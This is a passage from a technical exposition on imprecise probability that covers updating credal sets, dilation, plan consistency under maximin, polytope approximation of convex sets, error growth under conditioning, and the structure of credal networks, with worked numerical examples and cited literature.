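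The alternative is bisection, which Cozman attributes to Michael Lavine. The agent guesses μ, computes the lower expectation of the bet that pays f − μ if B occurs, and raises or lowers its guess according to the sign. To find the lower probability of a given "a or b", it might start with μ = 0.5. The bet then pays 0.5 on a, −0.5 on b and nothing on c, and its lower expectation is −0.2, so the guess was too high. The next guess, 0.25, gives zero, so the lower probability is 0.25. Usually the agent has to keep halving the interval, but twenty rounds locate a probability to within a millionth. Bisection is useful when the agent has a fast formula for lower expectations, such as the Choquet integral, because they are all it needs to compute.

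With either method, the agent can keep its original constraints and record the evidence. Writing out constraints for the updated set could take far more space, because eliminating the outcomes that B rules out can multiply the number of inequalities. If the agent later learns C, it conditions the original set on "B and C", which gives the same result as conditioning twice.

### Evidence that may have probability zero

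Conditioning is undefined for a distribution that gives the evidence probability zero. Gong and Meng (2017) note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that Seidenfeld and Wasserman avoid this problem by requiring the evidence to have a positive lower probability. An agent can't always meet this requirement, since it may be unsure whether an event is possible.

Suppose the agent's credal set has two generators, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1), and the agent learns "a or b". The standard rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to drop the members that gave the evidence probability zero and condition the rest. Every remaining member then gives a posterior probability of 0.25 to a, so the answer is precise. Natural extension is more cautious and allows any probability from 0 to 1, because the agent's original bounds allowed "a or b" to have probability zero and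 so don't constrain the probability of a given that evidence. The equation for μ doesn't determine which rule to use, because every value from 0 to 0.25 solves it. A bisection that finds the largest solution implements the standard rule.

With a finite list, the agent can easily drop members by deleting the generators that gave the evidence probability zero. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the generators. If the second generator had been (0.001, 0, 0.999), its posterior probability for a would be 1, and the agent's interval would run from 0.25 to 1. Conditioning on improbable evidence can magnify small errors in the stored set in the same way.

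A third approach makes conditional probabilities part of the model from the start. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) uses "full conditional" probability measures, which define probabilities given any possible event, including events with probability zero. The agent can therefore always update its beliefs, but it must store more information.

### Infinite sets of priors that are easy to update

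Robust Bayesian statistics studies how conclusions change when the prior varies over a set. Many of the standard sets of priors have infinitely many extreme points, so no finite list of points describes them exactly, but they can still be updated with little computation.

A coin with an unknown chance θ of heads comes up heads 7 times in 10 flips. With a uniform prior, the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 rises from 0.5 to 0.887. A contamination class of priors has an extreme point for every value of θ, with the whole free fraction ε on that value. With ε = 0.1, the prior probability that θ exceeds 1/2 is between 0.45 and 0.55. To find the upper bound after the flips, the agent puts the free fraction on θ = 0.7, which fits the data best. For the lower bound, it uses θ = 0.5, the best-fitting value that doesn't exceed 1/2. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 1/2 is therefore between 0.776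 and 0.915. In general, the agent only has to search over values of θ, not whole distributions.

A **density-ratio class** contains every prior whose density, divided by that of a base prior, varies by at most a factor of k. The odds of any event can then differ from the base odds by at most a factor of k in either direction. Bayes' rule multiplies all the densities by the same likelihood, which cancels when one density is divided by another. Caprio and colleagues prove that updating two densities on a common likelihood therefore leaves the ratio between their largest and smallest quotients unchanged. So the agent updates the base prior in the ordinary way and keeps the same k. With k = 2 and a uniform base, the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 starts between 1/3 and 2/3 and ends between 0.80 and 0.94. Since k never shrinks, the intervals narrow only when the base probabilities move toward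 0 or 1.

**The imprecise Dirichlet model**, which Walley introduced in 1996, is for count data. A Dirichlet prior over the chances of several outcomes works like a record of s imaginary earlier observations, divided among the outcomes in some proportion. Walley's model fixes s and includes the priors for every possible division. If an outcome has occurred m times in n trials, its probability on the next trial ranges from m/(n + s), when none of the imaginary observations were of that outcome, to (m + s)/(n + s), when all of them were. With s = 2, seven successes in ten trials give a range of 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. The agent needs to store only s and the counts.

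Before any data, the bounds are 0 and 1, and after n trials they are s/(n + s) apart. The bounds don't depend on how the agent classifies the other outcomes. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) uses Walley's example of a bag from which someone draws three blue marbles, two green and one red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, whether or not the agent distinguishes blue from green. A uniform prior gives 2/9 if the agent distinguishes them and 2/8 otherwise.

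The choice of s determines how quickly the model learns. Bernard explains that as s approaches 0, the model learns too quickly and becomes certain of heads after a single head, while as s grows without limit, it never learns anything. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. This may be too small for rare events. With s = 2, the upper probability of a failure is only 0.02 after 98 trials without one. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a reliability engineering study, concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts. The study instead bounds both s and the prior expectations, so that the posterior interval is wider when the data conflict with the prior.

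These formulas are for particular quantities. Bernard notes that for more complicated functions of the chances, the extreme values often but not always occur when nearly all the imaginary observations are of one outcome, so the agent may have to solve a harder optimisation problem.

### When the likelihood is imprecise too

An agent that is unsure how reliable its evidence is may hold a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) handle this for neural networks by computing one posterior for each pair of an extreme prior and an extreme likelihood. M priors and k likelihoods for the whole dataset give Mk posteriors. But if the likelihood can change from one observation to the next, T observations have k^T possible sequences of likelihoods, each with its own product. With two possible likelihoods per observation and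 thirty observations, there are more than a billion sequences.

Suppose a sensor tests whether a machine is faulty, and its readings are correct with probability 0.7 or 0.9. It reports "faulty" three times and "fine" once, and the prior probability of a fault is 1/2. If the sensor's accuracy is the same for all four readings, there are two cases to compute, and the posterior probability of a fault is between 0.845 and 0.988. If its accuracy can change between readings, there are 16 possible sequences of accuracies, and the interval widens to between 0.585 and 0.997. The lower bound assumes an accuracy of 0.7 for the three "faulty" readings and 0.9 for the "fine" reading.

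The agent can find this wider interval without listing the sequences. Each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by some factor, and the choice of accuracy for one reading doesn't affect the factors available for the others. The highest possible odds are therefore the prior odds times the highest factor at each step, here 9 × 9 × 9 × 3/7. The lowest odds use the lowest factor at each step, so thirty readings need only sixty factors.

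This always works for two hypotheses, and it works for any number if the likelihood of the data under each one is bounded separately. To maximise the posterior probability of one hypothesis, the agent uses the highest likelihood for that hypothesis and the lowest for each of the others at every step. If the observations are identical, the order of the likelihoods doesn't matter, so two candidate likelihoods and thirty observations give at most 31 different products.

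Updating becomes computationally hard when there are three or more hypotheses and each candidate likelihood fixes the values for all of them together. Suppose that at every step the two candidates agree about the first hypothesis but swap the values for the second and third, which have equal prior probabilities. To maximise the posterior probability of the first hypothesis, the agent has to make the products of the likelihoods for the other two as equal as possible, so the best choice at each step depends on the choices at all the others. This problem includes splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same product, which is NP-hard. The number of combinations also grows in networks of variables, where Cozman's simplest exact method needs one ordinary Bayesian computation for every combination of corners of the local credal sets.

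### Learning from complete ignorance

An agent that starts with the set of all priors never learns. Suppose its prior probability for a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1, and it gets a reading that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine, so a prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the posteriors from the other priors still cover every value in between. The interval is unchanged, and no amount of evidence would narrow it.

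Walley regarded this as the natural consequence of a rather trivial model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and pointed out that nearly vacuous priors can still lead to reasonable conclusions. If the agent instead starts with the interval from 0.01 to 0.99, three such readings raise its lower probability to 0.88. Susanna Rinard argues that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the updating rule to remove priors that made the evidence extremely improbable.

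However, two principles favor starting from ignorance. An agent with no information should arguably treat all outcomes alike, and its probability for an event shouldn't depend on how finely it divides the alternatives. Walley proved that only the vacuous model satisfies both. The imprecise Dirichlet model is an attempt to satisfy them and still learn. It is vacuous about the next outcome, but not about every function of the unknown chances.

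*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that learning can fail if observations are imperfect. The model includes priors that give a probability of almost 1 to the outcome having zero chance. One reliable observation of the outcome rules out a zero chance. But if a sensor sometimes reports the outcome by mistake, however rarely, every report could be an error under these priors, so the lower probability stays at 0 no matter how many reports arrive. Medical tests are imperfect in this way, and Piatti and colleagues argue that nearly all real data are too.

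A finite list of priors avoids the problem if each prior gives every hypothesis nonzero probability, because then the list contains no priors arbitrarily close to certainty. The finite description helps the agent here, but the agent can no longer claim to have started from near-ignorance.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give the example of two flips of a coin. Each flip is fair, but the agent has no idea how the two are related. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2. Once the agent sees the first flip, whether it is heads or tails, the second might be certain to match it or certain to differ, so the probability of heads on the second is anywhere from 0 to 1.

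This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian's decision. Suppose an agent using maximin can pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second flip is heads. Before the first flip, the ticket has an expected profit of 0.1. After the first flip, whichever way it lands, the worst case is a loss of 0.4, so the agent would refuse the ticket and would therefore pay beforehand to avoid seeing that flip.

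Dilation can occur without strange coins. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, and a fair coin lands independently of the weather. If a reliable friend reports that the coin landed heads if and only if it will rain, the probability of heads widens from 0.5 to the interval [0.3, 0.6]. If the friend instead reports that it landed heads if and only if it will not rain, the probability widens to [0.4, 0.7]. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that any agent with an imprecise probability for some event will face dilation once it can also consider independent coin flips. Without added coins, whether dilation occurs depends on the shape of the set of probabilities, not its size. Among symmetric neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on an interval, only density-ratio classes are immune.

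In a published discussion of the paper, Constantinos Goutis responds that the agent already knew little about how the two events were related, and that looking at the probability of one event alone had hidden this. The philosopher Roger White objects that if the agent knows its probability will be 0 to 1 whatever it learns, it should adopt that interval now. But the two possible posterior sets differ, even though they give the same interval for the second flip. Every distribution in one set assigns probability 1 to heads on the first flip, while every distribution in the other assigns probability 1 to tails. Each distribution in the original set also satisfies White's principle, because its current probability is the average of its possible future ones.

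Others would change the update rule. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, calculates the upper probability of A given B by dividing the upper probability of "A and B" by the upper probability of B. In the hexagon this gives an interval from 0.333 to 0.556 after "a or b", instead of 0.25 to 0.625. In effect, the rule keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most probable. This doesn't help with the two flips, because every member of the set gives the first flip the same probability. Gong and Meng also show that Dempster's rule and another alternative, the Geometric rule, can have opposite effects, with the same evidence making beliefs more precise under one and less precise under the other. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as a reason to study rules that can narrow an interval where the generalised Bayes rule would widen it.

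It is less clear how often dilation affects the quantities an agent cares about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of this, and advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about dilation nor to dismiss it. They mention an expert system whose designers avoided gathering the information that causes it. A better answer for an agent that uses maximin is to decide before the first flip to buy the ticket whatever happens. This plan has an expected profit of 0.1 under every distribution in the agent's set, and seeing the flip hurts the agent only if it then abandons the plan.

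### Changing plans after evidence

An agent that chooses by maximin may want to abandon its plan even when it foresaw the evidence. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, gives an example. Someone draws a marble and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. The agent can hold either of two bets that pay 1, and the table gives their lower expectations.

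| Bet | Before any news | If told "not yellow" | If told "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue or yellow" | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Red or yellow" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Before learning whether the marble is yellow, the agent prefers "blue or yellow". If it learns that the marble isn't yellow, it prefers "red or yellow", because there might be no blue marbles, while the probability of red is at least 30/90. If it learns that the marble is yellow, the bets are equally good because both win. So whichever it learns, it considers "red or yellow" at least as good as "blue or yellow", although it preferred "blue or yellow" beforehand.

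This happens because a bet on "blue or yellow" is hedged. Fewer blue marbles mean more yellow ones, so the proportion doesn't matter until the news separates the two colours. After that, the worst case for the bet is calculated without the yellow marbles that would have made up for the missing blue ones.

This can lower the agent's expected winnings. Suppose the agent holds a bet on "blue or yellow" and, after learning that the marble isn't yellow, can pay 0.2 to swap it for a bet on red. It will accept, since swapping raises its minimum expected value from 0 to 1/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.13. But before the agent learns anything, a plan to swap if the marble isn't yellow pays 0.8 on red, −0.2 on blue and 1 on yellow. If all sixty non-red marbles are blue, the plan's expected value is only 0.13, compared with 2/3 for keeping the original bet.

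The agent can avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance and following it. But then the updated set isn't enough to choose its actions. The agent must either remember the plan, which has to cover every possible sequence of evidence, or keep its original set and reconsider the whole problem each time. Much of the appeal of updating is that it lets an agent forget the possibilities that didn't happen.

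Another option is to require rectangularity, which lets the agent choose the worst case separately at each step and makes its plans consistent. In the urn example, however, the smallest rectangular set containing the original one allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, so it loses the information that exactly 30 marbles are red. The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information by carrying forward the value of what would have happened had the evidence been different, which requires storing more than probabilities.

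## What is lost when a closed set is replaced by a finitely generated one

A finite list of distributions is easy to update, but many credal sets have infinitely many corners. Suppose an agent has observed each of three outcomes 66 times. A standard approximate 95 per cent confidence region for their probabilities is a disc of radius 0.1 around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), measured in Euclidean distance. A disc is not finitely generated, but the agent can store a polygon instead and accept some error.

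### Approximating from inside or outside

An inner approximation, such as a polygon with its corners on the rim of the disc, contains only members of the true set. An outer approximation, such as a polygon whose sides touch the rim, contains the whole true set. An agent that samples members of a set gets an inner approximation, and one that records only some of the bounds that hold gets an outer one. Approximate algorithms for credal networks also come in both kinds.

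An inner approximation may leave out the worst distribution, so its lower expectations can be too high and the agent overconfident. An outer approximation can include distributions worse than any in the true set, so its lower expectations can be too low and the agent too cautious. If these errors are at most δ, a maximin agent using either approximation picks an action whose true lower expectation is within δ of the best available. But only the outer approximation guarantees the agent at least the value it calculated. Under maximality, an outer approximation can lead the agent to keep actions it should reject, and an inner one can lead it to reject actions it should keep.

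Interval arithmetic gives outer bounds quickly by carrying a lower and an upper bound through a calculation. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses it as a first check before methods that take more computation. The bounds always contain the true range but are often too wide. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, the chance of no rain is between 0.4 and 0.7, and adding the two intervals gives "rain or no rain" a probability between 0.7 and 1.3. This loses the information that the two probabilities sum to 1. Interval arithmetic can also give one unknown different values in different places. If rain on each of two days is independent and has the same unknown chance, between 0.3 and 0.6, then the probability of rain on the first day only is between 0.21 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives 0.12 to 0.42.

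The Hausdorff distance between the true set and its approximation limits the error in every lower expectation. If this distance is e, and p is the distribution in one set that gives a bet its lowest expected value, then the other set has a member q within e of p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bet's expected values under p and q differ by at most e times the size of the bet. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each payoff and the average payoff. The same argument holds with the sets swapped, so the two lower expectations also differ by at most e times the size. The example bet, which pays 10 on a, nothing on b and 5 on c, has size √50 ≈ 7.07, so its lower expectations under two sets 0.01 apart differ by at most about 0.07. For convex sets, some bet always reaches the bound, so it cannot be tightened.

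### How many corners a curved set needs

Replacing a disc of radius r with a regular polygon that has N corners on the disc's rim gives an error of at most r(1 − cos(π/N)), the distance from the middle of a side to the rim. With ten corners, the error is 0.049r. For the confidence region above, this is 0.0049, so the lower expectation of the example bet is off by at most 0.035. *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) notes that the error is about π²r/(2N²), so doubling the number of corners divides it by four.

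The error also depends on where the corners are. If the agent picks ten points on the rim at random, the largest gap between neighbours averages about 105 degrees, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4r, eight times that of the regular polygon. Hoehner reports that random polytopes can be nearly as good as the best ones when error is measured by missing volume. But a maximin agent's decision may depend on the direction where the gap is widest.

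The number of corners needed grows quickly with dimension. A credal set over n outcomes has up to d = n − 1 dimensions. In the 1970s Dudley, and independently Bronshtein and Ivanov, proved that any convex set with diameter 1 can be approximated to within error e using only about e^(−(d−1)/2) constraints (Dudley) or corners (Bronshtein and Ivanov). A flat patch of width w deviates from a curved surface by about w², so patches can be about √e wide, and covering the (d − 1)-dimensional boundary takes about e^(−(d−1)/2) of them. The table gives this number for three and eleven outcomes.

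| Error as a share of the diameter | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3 | 32,000 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1 billion |
| 1/1,000 | 32 | 32 trillion |

These figures omit a constant that depends on d. For a polygon inscribed in a disc, the constant is about 1.6, so an error of 1/100 of the diameter requires 16 corners. *Thrifty approximations of convex bodies by polytopes* (2012) gives a bound for symmetric sets that holds uniformly in all dimensions. The bound is roughly the square root of the (3/e)^d corners that a cruder argument requires.

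Choosing the distributions more cleverly can't avoid this growth in general. *Optimal Volume-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (Arya and Mount, 2023) states that the classical rate is sufficient and, for balls, necessary. Thin sets need fewer constraints, because the diameter in the formula can be replaced with that of a ball of the same volume. In three dimensions, a disc one unit across and 0.03 thick has the same volume as a ball 0.36 across, which cuts the bound by almost two thirds. If the set is thinner than e in some direction, the agent can flatten it in that direction and work in one dimension fewer. So an agent with many outcomes may need only a short list if its uncertainty is large in only a few directions.

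Dudley's method builds an outer approximation by spreading points over a sphere around the set, finding the nearest member of the set to each, and keeping the constraint that touches the set there. *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives a self-contained proof that this works. Bronshtein and Ivanov's inner approximation takes mixtures of such nearest points. Neither method keeps both the corners and the constraints few in number, and a polytope with few corners can have a huge number of constraints. *Optimal Bound on the Combinatorial Complexity of Approximating Polytopes* (Arya, Arya and da Fonseca, 2019) proves that one polytope can achieve the classical rate for both.

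All these counts apply to an agent that needs accurate answers for every possible bet. An agent that knows its m actions in advance can store the worst distribution for each. Whatever the shape of the set, these m distributions give the exact lower expectation of every action, though not of randomised mixtures of the actions.

Some curved sets also have short exact descriptions. The lower expectation of a bet over a ball is its expected value at the centre, minus the radius times the size of the bet. For the confidence region, the example bet has a lower expectation of 5 − 0.1 × 7.07 ≈ 4.29. The agent needs to store only the centre and the radius to compute any lower expectation exactly. If every member of the ball gives the evidence a positive probability, conditioning turns the ball into an ellipsoid, which has a similar formula.

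### When the agent has only a few bounds

An agent may have to approximate a credal set it cannot see in full. For example, it may know only an expert's lower expectations for a few bets. The natural extension uses the largest set consistent with those values, so this set is an outer approximation of the expert's. Škulj asks how large the approximation error can be.

If the expert's set reaches all six bounds of the hexagon, it must touch every side but need not contain every corner. The triangle with corners (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) touches all six sides, so it gives a, b and c the same probability intervals as the hexagon. However, its lower expectation for the example bet is 3.5, while the natural extension gives 3. No set that reaches these six bounds can have a lower expectation above 3.5 for this bet, because it must contain a point on the side where b has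 probability 0.6, and the bet's expectation is at most 3.5 on that side.

The same reasoning gives the largest possible error for any single bet. The agent finds the bet's highest expected value on each side, takes the smallest of these values, and subtracts the natural extension. In higher dimensions the agent uses faces instead of sides, and can skip any face that comes only from the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative.

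To bound the error over all bets at once, Škulj groups the bets by the corner where each has its lowest expected value. Each corner's bets form its normal cone. Apart from added constants, these are the nonnegative combinations of the bets whose bounds meet at that corner. For each corner E and another corner F on the same face, Škulj then finds the bet in E's cone whose expected value rises most from E to F, relative to the bet's size. This is done by fixing the rise at 1 and minimising the squared size, which is a quadratic program.

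In Škulj's example, five bounds produce a pentagon, and two of its corners are approximately (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) and (0.15, 0.37, 0.48). The distance between them is 0.3191. A bet could gain this much per unit of size only if its payoffs pointed from the first corner to the second, and no such bet has its lowest expected value at the first corner. Among the bets that do have their lowest expected value there, the best pays 1 on the second outcome and −1 on the first, and it gains 0.2089 per unit of size. The distance between corners can therefore be much larger than the error.

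For each corner, the full method finds the face where this gain is smallest, then reports the largest result over all corners. This bound can be somewhat too high because the method chooses the face before the bet, though Škulj describes the bound as exact. For the hexagon, it gives an error of 0.122 per unit of size, while applying the single-bet calculation to every bet gives a maximum of 0.093. That maximum occurs for a bet that pays 5 on a, −4 on b and −1 on c.

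Computing the bound takes far more work than using the approximation. The algorithm starts by listing every corner of the natural extension, which an agent working from constraints would prefer to avoid. With v corners and n constraints in d dimensions, it may then have to solve about d²v²/n quadratic programs. In Škulj's tests on random lower probabilities with seven outcomes, the natural extension had 2,745 corners on average, and about 587,000 quadratic programs remained after a shortcut had eliminated 85 per cent of them. The bound is most useful when there are few constraints, because the error is then largest, and it is also easier to compute then.

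### How conditioning magnifies errors

An error that is harmless at first can grow when the agent receives evidence. Suppose p and q are within total-variation distance e, meaning that their probabilities for any event differ by at most e. For an event A and evidence B,

p(A | B) − q(A | B) = [p(A and B) − q(A and B)]/p(B) + q(A | B)[q(B) − p(B)]/p(B).

Each term is at most e/p(B) in size, so the two conditional probabilities differ by at most 2e/p(B). If two credal sets are within e of each other, we can pair each member of one with a member of the other that is within e of it. After conditioning, the sets are therefore within 2e divided by the lower probability of B. With e = 0.01 and a lower probability of 0.05, this bound is 0.4, so an error of one percentage point could grow to as much as forty.

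The true limit is half of this, because the two terms can't reach their maximum together. Let c = q(A | B), let x be the amount by which p exceeds q on "A and B", and let y be the amount by which q exceeds p on "B without A". The difference is [(1 − c)x + cy]/p(B). The numerator is a weighted average of x and y, neither of which exceeds e, so the difference is at most e/p(B), or 0.2 in the example. It reaches 0.2 if p gives "A and B" probability 0.03 and "B without A" probability 0.02, and q gives them 0.02 and 0.03, which makes the conditional probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

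Long sequences of evidence make the guarantee very weak. Any particular sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.01 after seeing such a sequence, the agent would need an error below about 10⁻¹¹ before conditioning. The actual error may be much smaller than the guarantee, but the agent can't rely on that. Conditioning preserves the direction of the error, since an inner approximation stays inside the true set and an outer one still contains it.

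The agent can avoid the growth by limiting the ratio between stored and true probabilities instead of the difference. If a stored distribution gives every outcome a probability within a factor of 1.01 of the true one, its odds between any two events stay within about 2 per cent of the true odds, whatever the evidence. This holds for the same reason that updating a density-ratio class leaves k unchanged. But the agent needs the same relative accuracy for tiny probabilities as for large ones, and it can store a probability of zero only where the true one is zero.

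### Infinitely many outcomes

Many quantities, such as a position between 0 and 1, have infinitely many possible values. Whether a finite list of distributions can then approximate a credal set depends on how we measure closeness.

In the weak topology, two distributions are close if they give similar expected values to continuous rewards (those without jumps). Caprio and colleagues study credal sets on a compact space, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. The set of all distributions on such a space is also compact in the weak topology, so for any error e, we can choose finitely many members of a credal set such that every other member is within e of at least one of them. Caprio and colleagues also prove that taking mixtures never increases the Hausdorff distance between two sets, so the set generated by the chosen members is within e of the original. Finitely generated sets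 can therefore approximate every credal set on a compact space as closely as we like.

For example, an agent that knows nothing about a position between 0 and 1 can replace the set of all distributions with the mixtures of 101 certainties, at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Moving probability by at most 0.005 turns any distribution into one of these mixtures. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, its lower expectation is therefore off by at most 0.005L. For a reward that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. If the reward rises over a distance of 0.001 instead, the bound is 5, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

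Constraints can approximate the set from outside. According to Caprio and colleagues, the upper expectations of a suitable countable family of continuous quantities determine a credal set uniquely, so an agent can store the first hundred of them and add more as needed. But with infinitely many outcomes, a finite list of constraints usually describes a set with infinitely many extreme points. For instance, the single constraint that the mean is at least 0.5 allows every distribution that is certain of one position at or above 0.5, and each of these distributions is an extreme point. So an agent can no longer convert freely between a finite list of constraints and a finite list of extreme points, even in principle.

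A finite list of distributions, however long, can fail completely to approximate a credal set in total variation. Each distribution on the list gives positive probability to at most countably many exact positions, so almost every position x has probability zero under all of them and their mixtures. If the true credal set includes the distribution that assigns probability 1 to x, that distribution is at total-variation distance 1, the maximum, from every listed distribution and every mixture of them.

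The problem arises with rewards that jump, such as a prize for hitting an exact value or a penalty for crossing a sharp threshold. Suppose a reward is 0 at x and 1 everywhere else. Its lower expectation is 0 under the true set and 1 under the stored one, so the agent is certain of a reward it may not get.

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) gives an example in which the position comes from a random process. Suppose each digit of a number in base 3 is 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise. If p is zero, the number is 0.222..., which equals 1. If p is 0.001, the number's mean is 0.999, but a 0 eventually appears among the digits, so the probability that the number is exactly 1 falls from 1 to 0. A credal set containing the distributions for every p from 0 to 0.001 therefore has members that give nearly the same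 expectations for smooth functions but assign this event probabilities of 1 and 0.

Edalat and colleagues use domain theory, a mathematical theory of computation by successive approximation, to handle such boundaries cautiously. They describe an event by one open region where it definitely occurs and another where it definitely doesn't, leaving any boundary undecided. The lower probability of the first region and the upper probability allowed by the second form an interval. Better outer approximations tighten this interval towards the true bounds without excluding anything possible. Edalat and colleagues propose polytopes as the approximating sets and compute with the polytopes' corners. But with infinitely many outcomes, mixtures of finitely many distributions are too thin to enclose a credal set in this way, so the outer approximations need constraints.

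An agent that stores a finite list therefore needs rewards that change gradually, or distributions placed exactly at the jumps. The same applies to evidence. Caprio and colleagues prove that updating is continuous in the weak topology if the likelihood is continuous and positive everywhere, as it is for a sensor with smooth errors. Learning whether the position is above a sharp threshold doesn't meet this condition.

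### What closure and convexity discard

Even a general credal set omits some information, because it has to be closed and convex.

Closure removes the difference between strict and weak inequalities. If an agent believes that a is more probable than b, a bet that wins 1 on a and loses 1 on b has a positive expected value under every distribution the agent considers possible. Closing the set of distributions with p(a) > p(b) adds those with p(a) = p(b), under which the bet's expected value is 0. The greatest lower bound on the expected value is 0 with or without closure. A maximin agent with the closed set is therefore indifferent between accepting and declining the bet, and declining becomes acceptable under E-admissibility.

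Closure also affects beliefs about what is possible. If the agent knows only that B has a positive probability, closing the set adds distributions that give B probability zero, which causes the conditioning problems described earlier. Walley preferred to model uncertainty by the set of bets an agent accepts, which can represent choices at the boundary. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) proposes another richer model, a collection of constraints on probabilities that contains every constraint implied by finitely many of its members. Such a collection could contain "a has a positive probability" together with "a has a probability below 1/n" for every n. No distribution satisfies all of these constraints, but some distribution satisfies any finite number of them. For a maximin agent, closure matters little except in ties and when conditioning on events that may have probability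 zero.

Taking the convex hull of a set doesn't change its lower expectations either, since these depend only on the extreme points. Lower expectations determine a closed convex set uniquely, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) explains, but we can't tell from them whether the agent's original set was convex.

The difference matters for E-admissibility. If the agent in the earlier coin example knew that the probability of heads was either exactly 0.28 or exactly 0.70, it would be right to reject action 3, which is admissible only under mixtures of the two. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, call keeping such an action unnecessary indecisiveness.

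They also object that convexity discards judgements of independence. In their main example, the agent knows that two tosses of a coin are independent and have the same chance θ of heads, between 0.1 and 0.5. An equal mixture of the two extreme coins gives two heads probability 0.13 and heads followed by tails probability 0.17. Under this mixture, $13 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 on two heads, and $25.50 is a fair price for one that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. But if the agent buys the first ticket and sells the second, its expected profit is 250θ² − 150θ + 12.5 dollars. This is zero if θ is 0.1 or 0.5 and negative for every value in between, with an expected loss of $10 at θ = 0.3.

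This is a good argument against acting on an arbitrary member of a convex set, but a weaker one against convexity itself. The mixture represents the belief that θ is either exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.5, and acting on it loses money because it rules out the values in between. A maximin agent that considers the whole set would decline the pair of trades because their lower expectation is −$10.

But an agent that stores a finite list of distributions might not decline the trades. As θ varies, the distributions over the two tosses trace a curve, and every point on it is an extreme point of the convex set. If the agent stores only the curve's two endpoints, it calculates that the trades break even in the worst case. Storing five evenly spaced values of θ would reduce the largest possible error to about $0.63 for any trades with the same θ² term. With longer sequences of tosses, the curve spans more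 dimensions.

Kyburg and Pittarelli suggest that nonconvex sets may be just as tractable. This is doubtful for independence, because it is hard to check whether constraints that multiply probabilities are consistent. Credal networks avoid storing the curved set by storing a small credal set for each variable and multiplying the probabilities when the agent needs an answer. This moves the computational difficulty from storage to inference.

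## Credal networks under strong independence: how hard inference is

A Bayesian network stores one distribution over many variables as a set of small tables, one per variable. Arrows run to each variable from its parents and never form a cycle. Each table gives its variable's distribution for every combination of the parents' values, and the probability of a complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table. For thirty true-or-false variables with at most two parents each, the tables need at most 120 numbers, while listing the probability of every outcome would take more than a billion.

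A credal network has the same graph as a Bayesian network, but each row of each table holds a credal set instead of a single distribution. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) illustrates the need for this with an American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When someone asked its authors for odds, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. A network for this problem might link a coup to a change of regime, the change of regime to a Soviet decision to invade, and that decision to a military build-up. Each row could hold an interval that covers the range of the experts' estimates.

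### From local tables to a joint set

Consider a chain of three true-or-false variables, in which rain can cause a flood and a flood can close a road. The agent has five intervals:

- rain has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6,
- a flood has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 if it rains,
- a flood has a probability between 0 and 0.1 if it doesn't rain,
- the road closes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if there is a flood,
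- the road closes with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 if there is no flood.

This network is separately specified, meaning that choosing a distribution in one row doesn't restrict the choice in any other. The alternative is to list whole tables, which lets the agent link the rows. But a variable with ten true-or-false parents has 1,024 rows, so if each row has two extreme points, there are 2^1024 possible tables to list.

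Choosing one endpoint from each of the five intervals gives one of 2^5 = 32 ordinary Bayesian networks. The strong extension of the credal network is the set of all mixtures of these networks' joint distributions. Mauá and Cozman prove that it is the largest credal set that satisfies strong independence, and that every combination of local extreme points is one of its extreme points. The mixtures may not satisfy the independence relations that the graph describes, but including them doesn't change any lower or upper expectation.

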